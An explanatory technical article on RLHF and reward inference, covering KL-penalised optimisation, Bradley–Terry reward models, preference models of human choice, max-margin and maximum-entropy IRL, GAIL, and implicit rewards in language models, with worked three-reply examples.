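# Inferring a Reward from Behaviour and Training on It in RLHF

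## Rewards, policies and the two halves of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, on a task where nobody can write a formula for success. Developers gather evidence of what people want, such as their choices between two answers, and use it to fit a function that scores every output. They then adjust the model to produce higher-scoring outputs. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into a model that follows instructions, and developers still rely on the method in 2026.

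The fitted function, or *inferred reward*, is only an estimate of the *true reward*, which defines success. Training uses the inferred reward. In commercial training nobody can look up the true reward, but in an experiment a researcher can choose one, produce behaviour from it, infer a reward from that behaviour and compare the estimate with the original.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its output. Given a prompt $x$, a language model's policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and the model samples a response from this distribution. A reward function $r(x, y)$ assigns a number to each response, and a higher number means a better response. A policy's expected reward is the average reward of the responses it generates.

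Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. Before any reward training, the model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The most likely reply has the lowest reward, and the model's expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70.

The model before reward training is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Most often it is a model that developers have already tuned to follow instructions, though according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chapter of an online textbook, an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also fill the role. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policy away from it:

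$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is the average, over responses the new policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

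Swapping the two policies generally changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the order used here, the divergence for a model that always gives one reply depends on how rare that reply was under the reference policy. It is 0.69 nats for a model that always gives A and 1.61 nats for one that always gives C.

### Inferring a reward, then maximising it

RLHF usually begins with supervised training on good examples, which produces the reference policy. In the two halves that follow, developers infer a reward function from behaviour and then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy.

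The behaviour can be a labeller's choice of the best of several answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward that makes those choices likely, commonly under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer over another depends on the difference in their rewards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale.

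Demonstrations, in which a person writes the answer that the model should have given, are another source of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes two ways to use them. Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrator's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour, and a policy can then be trained on that reward.

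The observed behaviour can also be the outputs of an already trained model, and the aim is then to recover the reward behind them. A researcher who trained the model knows the true reward and can check the estimate against it.

Whatever the evidence, the second half has the same standard form. Writing $r$ for the inferred reward, training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

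averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ is a price. At $\beta = 1$, a change that adds one nat of divergence pays for itself only if it adds more than one unit of expected reward.

Researchers give two reasons for penalizing a policy as it moves away from the reference policy. One is error in the reward. A reward model, the neural network that holds the inferred reward, learns from responses that resemble the reference policy's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses diverge from those. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization*, along with the need to keep outputs varied.

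Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, base their whole argument on variety in the model's output. Without the penalty, the best policy in the three-reply example gives C every time, even if the reward is perfectly accurate, because expected reward alone includes no bonus for giving different answers. They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of repetitive or less fluent text from translation, summarisation and dialogue systems. They concede that for a task such as translation one may want only the single best output, but point out that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty.

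A perfect reward would let $\beta$ fall to zero if error in the reward were the only reason for the penalty, but some penalty should remain if variety matters for its own sake.

### A response as a single choice

Reinforcement learning developed around long sequences of decisions, such as the moves of a game. A language model also works in steps, generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is deterministic and known, so only the reward is missing, and it has to come from data.

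Nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens, and the reward model in the usual set-up scores only the complete response, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model can therefore be treated as making a single choice from a very long list of complete responses. Reinforcement learning calls this kind of one-step problem a bandit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for its own training environment, in which a prompt arrives, the model responds, the response earns a reward and the episode ends.

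The KL term is the same whether a response is treated as a single action or as a sequence of tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, and a training program can compute it as the text is generated.

The shortcut does not cover an agent that runs a search or executes code partway through its answer, because the agent then receives text it did not generate, and what happens next depends on more than the policy. Such tasks need the full sequential treatment. For a single reply to a single prompt, the one-step picture is exact, and the example with three replies differs from the real problem only in the number of possible replies.

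### The optimal policy

Once the problem is a single choice, the objective has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by the constant $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Here is the example with $\beta = 1$.

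| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to $Z \approx 2.79$. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the new policy is 0.32 nats from the reference. Reply B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29, even though its reward is higher than the reference policy's average. A reply gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, here about 1.03, and B's reward is slightly below that.

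A short calculation shows why no other policy does better. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy being trained appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two policies match. The objective is therefore largest at $\pi = \pi^*$, where it equals $\beta \log Z$, or 1.03 in the example. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.70, since there is no penalty to subtract. Always giving C gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of 1.61, so it scores 0.39, less than the unchanged model.

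Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models, but the Bayesian reading is useful even without accepting that claim. It makes two features of the solution easy to see. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the evidence counts. A large value keeps the policy near the prior, and a value close to zero puts almost all the probability on the top-scoring response.

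For a real language model, computing the optimal policy directly from the formula is impractical, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible continuation. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ continuations. Practitioners therefore train the model gradually towards the optimum, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

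The formula is still useful for checking how close a trained policy is to the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a known reward, the output of a classifier that rates how positive a text is. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. After two million training continuations, their policies were still well short of that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

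### Origins

Inferring a reward from behaviour is older than language models. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for finding a reward that an expert agent's behaviour would maximise. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the expert with a human judge who compared pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games; 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's prose, but with 60,000 comparisons their summarising model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and the researchers suspected that labellers were checking for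 copying as a quick test of accuracy. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the full sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning to GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Learned rewards are now used alongside rewards that a program can check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage that uses both, sending each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. For competitive programming, the verifier compiles the model's C++ code and runs it on tests, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Conversation has no such test, so NVIDIA trained a separate chat model, mainly with RLHF, and later distilled its abilities into the final system.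 The scores came from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about responses before rating them. It compared every response with a fixed answer from another company's model, so the score depends only on the prompt and response, as the objective above requires.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same division of labour, but the policy network itself judges the responses. It grades them against written rubrics, replacing the usual reward models that output only a number, and DeepSeek trained its judging and answering jointly. The inferred reward therefore changes while the policy trains on it, whereas the closed-form solution assumes a fixed reward.

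Automatic checks have not made learned rewards redundant. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with a reward model on chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training with a mathematics verifier did, while the verifier's benefit on open-ended tasks levelled off regardless of the prompts used. The experiments covered only single-turn answers without extended reasoning. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners using learned rewards now tend to give the KL penalty a small fixed $\beta$, while many recipes for verifiable rewards omit the penalty. Omitting it is consistent with the first of the two reasons for having it, since a sound test of a program stays accurate however far the policy has moved.

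## Inferring a reward from comparisons and demonstrations

To infer a reward from behaviour, a researcher needs a record of what someone chose and an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. The record alone can at most rank the options by reward. If labellers usually prefer reply C to reply B, C presumably has the higher reward, but the gap could be 0.1 or 10. The assumption lets the researcher estimate the size of the gap from how often labellers prefer C.

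### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual assumption for comparisons in 1952, as a way to rank items from paired judgements. Give every response a positive strength, and let its chance of winning a comparison be its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as $\exp(r)$ keeps it positive whatever the reward $r$ is. For two responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a labeller prefers the first is then

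$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_1 - r_2))} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $\exp(r_1)$. The result is the logistic function $\sigma$, whose only input is the difference between the rewards. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

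In the three-reply example, B's reward exceeds A's by 1, so the model predicts that labellers prefer B to A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73% of the time. It predicts the same rate for C over B, and 88% for C over A, where the difference is 2. Conversely, a preference rate $p$ implies a reward difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$, so if 90% of labellers prefer one reply to another, its reward is higher by $\log 9$, about 2.2.

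The model cannot fit every set of preference rates. Three replies make three pairs but have only two independent reward differences, so any two preference rates determine the third. If labellers preferred B to A and C to B 73% of the time each, but C to A only 80% of the time, no three rewards would reproduce all three rates.

To fit a reward to data, a developer multiplies the predicted probabilities of all the observed choices, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. For $N$ comparisons, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the average loss is

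$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. If it scores one response higher by 1, its loss is 0.31 when the labeller agrees and 1.31 when the labeller disagrees. Training on an agreement widens the gap between the scores, and training on a disagreement narrows it. In both cases, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers prefer B to A, and the model scores B higher by 1. The 73 agreements contribute a gradient of 0.27 each and the 27 disagreements contribute 0.73 each in the opposite direction, so the totals cancel. The gap stops changing when the predicted frequency matches the observed one.

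If all 100 labellers prefer B, the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so no finite difference minimises it. Developers then need another constraint, such as a penalty on large network weights, and that constraint determines the size of the difference. The size matters later because the coefficient $\beta$ in the RLHF objective converts KL divergence into units of reward.

The reward model is normally a language model with a different output. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common design that joins the prompt and response into one sequence, takes the network's internal representation at the last position, and maps it to a single number with a linear layer. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers usually start from a trained language model because judging helpfulness requires understanding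 the text. Early reward models each covered one task, such as summarisation, but developers increasingly train general-purpose ones to score many kinds of response.

### Learning robot tasks and Atari games from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first tested the approach at scale in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. While an agent acted in a simulator and trained on the current inferred reward, a labeller compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and its total reward was the sum of the rewards at its steps. Labellers could also call two clips equal or decline to compare them.

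The researchers averaged several reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Choosing questions this way hurt performance on some tasks. The researchers also assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Under this assumption, no preference rate can exceed 95%, and a 90% rate implies a reward difference of 2.8, compared with 2.2 without it.

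Every task had a true reward that the agent never saw, so the researchers could score the final policies on it. They compared training on human labels with training on synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the inferred reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, which guided them earlier.

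The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents nearly matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but fell short of it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the true reward, because an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car and labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

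The researchers also tried fitting the reward model to a total score for each clip instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the scores were exact. This was probably because the scale of the rewards varied a lot, which made them hard to predict. So people's difficulty in giving consistent scores is not the only reason to use comparisons.

### When people choose differently

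The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular pattern in how people choose between responses, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward is distorted even with unlimited data. Suppose labellers answer at random 10% of the time, but a developer fits the plain Bradley–Terry model. A true reward difference of 1 produces a 71% preference, from which the developer infers a difference of 0.89. A true difference of 5 produces a 94% preference, from which the developer infers 2.8. The developer still ranks the two responses correctly in each case, but underestimates the larger difference by almost half.

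A deeper error is the standard model's assumption that people compare clips by adding up the rewards within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which this sum is clearly the wrong quantity. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the car hits it. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because its crash lies outside the clip, yet most people would prefer the second.

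Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most total reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. The clip with lower regret is more likely to win, through the same logistic function as before. In the first clip the car's prospects collapse between start and end, so its regret is high.

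To test the idea, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards and penalties expressed in dollars, and then asked for preferences between short segments of driving. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model's advantage over summed reward is modest, equivalent to giving the observed choice a typical probability of 57% instead of 54%. With small sets of preferences, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with large sets, rewards fitted under either model always did.

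The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares, and the regret model still predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that if people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function is the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage measures how each action compares with the best one available at that moment.

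This dispute mostly disappears for a language model that gives single replies. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both segments begin in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. Two complete replies to one prompt meet those conditions, but extracts from an agent's work on a long task generally do not.

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how large an error in the reward a small error in the model can cause. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume the demonstrator is noisily rational, taking better actions with higher probability, following the same kind of exponential rule as Bradley–Terry.

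They proved that, in the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model of a person's behaviour is almost right. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there can be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest that the problem allows. However, the proof relies on a very odd person, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

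They also proved a reassuring result for smoother behaviour. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde{\theta}$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the assumed one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

where the KL divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate improves.

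Experiments were consistent with the second result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who care too little about the future or overestimate their control. They also collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a policy that imitated these players, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

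This is good evidence that ordinary human biases do limited damage, though the researchers assumed that the data would identify a single reward given a correct model of the person. They also found a simple navigation problem in which their smoothness condition fails, and a developer could not tell from the data that it had failed.

### Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations show what an expert did but not which alternatives the expert rejected. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example. A good driver balances speed, distance from other cars, lane position and many other factors, and can demonstrate that balance far more easily than write it as a formula.

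They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. One feature might record whether the car has just collided with another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected total of each feature when the policy runs, with later steps discounted. Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's totals, $\mu_E$.

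The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin $t$:

$$\max_{t,\, w} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi_j) + t \;\text{ for every earlier policy } \pi_j, \quad \|w\|_2 \le 1$$

It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. When the margin falls below a small number $\epsilon$, no allowed weighting of the features makes the expert outperform every policy on the list by more than $\epsilon$. Some mixture of those policies therefore performs within about $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward, whatever the true weights are.

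The guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward, and that it works by matching the expert's feature totals. That is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't assure a researcher of learning what the expert was trying to achieve. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, performance falls in proportion to the discrepancy.

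This guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal, since the new policy only has to match what the expert achieved. But an inconsistent expert can reduce the margin to zero. Suppose an expert gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, like the optimal policy in the three-reply example. This mixture maximises expected reward only if all three replies have the same reward, because otherwise always giving the best reply would do better. With equal rewards, every other policy is optimal too, so the margin is zero.

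### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with inconsistent experts by giving every possible course of action some probability. Many probability distributions over behaviour match an expert's feature totals. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the match allows, so that it contains no preference the features do not require. For a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ and reward weights $\theta$, and with no chance in the environment, it is

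$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

The constant $Z(\theta)$ sums the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. Fitting chooses the weights that maximise the total log-probability of the demonstrations, $\sum_i \log P(\zeta_i \mid \theta)$. Each step adjusts the weights by the difference between the expert's feature totals and the totals the current model predicts, and at the optimum the two are equal.

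With only two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice among everything the expert could have done. The likelihood of a comparison therefore needs only two exponentials. For a demonstration, $Z$ sums over every possible path, and most of the difficulty of learning from demonstrations comes from that sum.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 75% for a margin-based method and 72%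 for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is small but statistically significant. The maximum-entropy model also gives a probability for every route, which the margin-based method cannot do.

The exponential rule is still an assumption about the demonstrator, and it is wrong in the three-reply example. Applied to probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, it gives B and C rewards of 0.49 and 1.08 relative to A, about half the true values of 1 and 2. These estimates are too low because the formula leaves out any prior tendency the expert had towards particular replies. The policy that produced these probabilities started from a reference policy that favoured A, and training on the reward had to overcome that tendency.

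### Adversarial imitation

Both of these methods have to solve a reinforcement-learning problem, or something close to it, each time they revise the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should pay for this. They began from the maximum-entropy problem, which can be written in terms of rewards as

$$\min_r \Big( \max_\pi \; H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]$$

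Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\pi_E$ is the expert policy. The best reward is one under which the expert's result is as close as possible to the best attainable result.

Ho and Ermon showed that if the reward can be any function, a policy trained on the inferred reward encounters each combination of situation and action exactly as often as the expert does. Inferring a reward and then maximising it is therefore an indirect way of matching the expert's behaviour. Exact matching fails with limited data because the policy would have to avoid everything missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore used an approximate match instead.

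Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier called a discriminator alongside the policy. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an action came from the policy and not from the expert, and the policy trains to make the two hard to distinguish. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) gives the objective as

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

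Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The current policy generates behaviour, the discriminator takes a training step to better distinguish it from the expert's, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with $-\log D$ as its reward.

GAIL needs no list of features and no rule connecting the expert's choices to a reward. It assumes only that the expert's behaviour, including any mistakes, is worth copying. But training leaves little that could be called a reward. In the three-reply example, with the same expert as before and the reference policy as the starting point, the best discriminator initially gives A, B and C rewards of 0.31, 0.68 and 1.29, which is the correct order. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator cannot tell them apart, and all three replies get the same reward of 0.69. Later work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning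 (AIRL) gave the discriminator a particular form so that a reusable reward could be extracted from it.

### Demonstrations and language models

Ordinary language-model training is a simple form of imitation. Next-token prediction raises the probability of each token that a human author wrote, given the text before it. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Its known weakness is that small mistakes accumulate, because after one error the model has to continue from text unlike its training data.

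Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning would do better on T5 and PaLM 2, two families of Google models that are now several generations old. Their main method was inverse soft Q-learning, which learns the policy and the reward together. They rewrote its loss as next-token prediction plus one extra term:

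$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[ -\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s') \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text with that token added, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The value $v(s)$ estimates the total reward still to come, including a bonus for entropy. The term in brackets is the reward that the policy and value function together imply for the token, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training keeps that reward near zero. Training is only next-token prediction when $\lambda = 0$.

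The extra term links each token to the ones after it and doesn't require the model to generate text, so it adds little training time. One update of the smallest T5 model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for plain next-token training and 451 for GAIL. On summarisation, translation and school mathematics problems, the method improved the quality of the outputs slightly and their variety more. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from a model already trained on the demonstrations, and it was very hard to keep stable on PaLM 2.

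No true reward existed for these tasks, so Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether the inferred reward of a response rose with standard measures of its quality. The rank correlation reached 0.65 for summaries, but was 0.43 for translations and only 0.17 for mathematics. These figures come from a variant in which 10% of the training examples were the model's own outputs. The researchers found such examples important for consistent correlations across tasks.

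The same algebra gives a reward for a model trained on next-token prediction alone. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, $f(s,a)$ for every possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. A maximum-entropy agent chooses actions by the same formula, with the total future reward of each action, its soft Q-value, in place of the logit. *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out a proof that the logits which best fit the training text are also the soft Q-values that best explain it as expert behaviour. With $V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp f(s,a')$, the reward for a token is

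$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Summed over a whole response, the values cancel except for the first and last. The value of the prompt is the same for every reply to it, and the value after the last token can be set to zero, so the rewards of replies to the same prompt differ only by their log-probabilities. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) takes the same approach and uses the average log-probability per token as a language model's reward for a response.

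The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the implicit reward is a good one. Any policy that gives every token nonzero probability is the optimal maximum-entropy policy for some reward, including a policy trained on bad text. In the three-reply example, the reference policy's implicit rewards are the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. They rank A first and C last, the reverse of the true order.

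Wulfmeier and colleagues had also measured this sort of reward, as the baseline for their own method. For models trained only on next-token prediction, its correlation with quality was practically zero, between −0.05 and 0.04 on every task. Their models were small by current standards, and the test compared a model's own outputs with one another, which is harder than telling good text from nonsense. Still, a reward that favours likely responses can be useful only to the extent that those responses are good.

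### Rewards written as code

A neural reward model is hard to inspect, so *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the inferred reward as a short Python program. The language model writes a set of candidate reward functions based on examples of expert and random behaviour. An evolutionary search then improves these programs. It uses the AIRL objective to score how well each program separates expert states from the others, and returns the better programs to the language model with examples they score wrongly. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program so far, and its behaviour is added to the negative examples.

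Sapora and colleagues used simulated tasks with known true rewards, so they could train one agent on the inferred reward and another on the true one. BabyAI is a set of maze puzzles with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that learn to move.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Trained on GRACE's reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, go to red ball (success rate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
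| BabyAI, open matching door (success rate) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BabyAI, one reward for many tasks (success rate) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Ant (total reward) | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid (total reward) | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per BabyAI task, and GAIL used 2,000. For the robot tasks, the GRACE figures are from the better of two language models that wrote its rewards, and the GAIL figures are from training with 200 demonstrations. GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls to find a reward for each robot task.

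The door task is the most informative row because it shows that a reward can score perfectly on recorded behaviour and still not produce a good policy. GRACE's programs perfectly separated expert from non-expert states on all 20 BabyAI tasks, including on demonstrations held back from the search. But an agent trained on the reward for the door task succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. This may be partly because a correct reward can still be hard to learn from. On another puzzle, agents got stuck until the researchers asked the language model to add credit for partial progress.

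Two features of the set-up make these results look somewhat better than they might elsewhere. First, BabyAI episodes end on success, and the researchers used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, which reveals the goal almost directly. Second, the expert was a program that solves the puzzles optimally. The method was also limited on Humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers that was hard for the language models to interpret. The researchers expect neural networks to remain the better choice for inputs such as images.

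### Cost, bad examples and competence

Each comparison is cheap to collect. Christiano and colleagues' 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment. However, each label carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration takes longer to produce but singles out one response from an enormous number, and with a strong enough starting point a few can be enough, as the eight maze solutions in GRACE were. Many developers already have demonstrations in the examples they use for supervised training. If the expert policy is itself a trained model, generating more demonstrations takes only computing time.

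Comparisons cover bad responses better than demonstrations do, because every pair includes a rejected response. Demonstrations contain no failures, so methods that learn from them have to find failures elsewhere. GAIL takes them from the policy in training, and GRACE mostly from random behaviour. But comparisons cover only the failures that the policy was producing when people compared its outputs. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had not learned from the early clips that such play was worthless.

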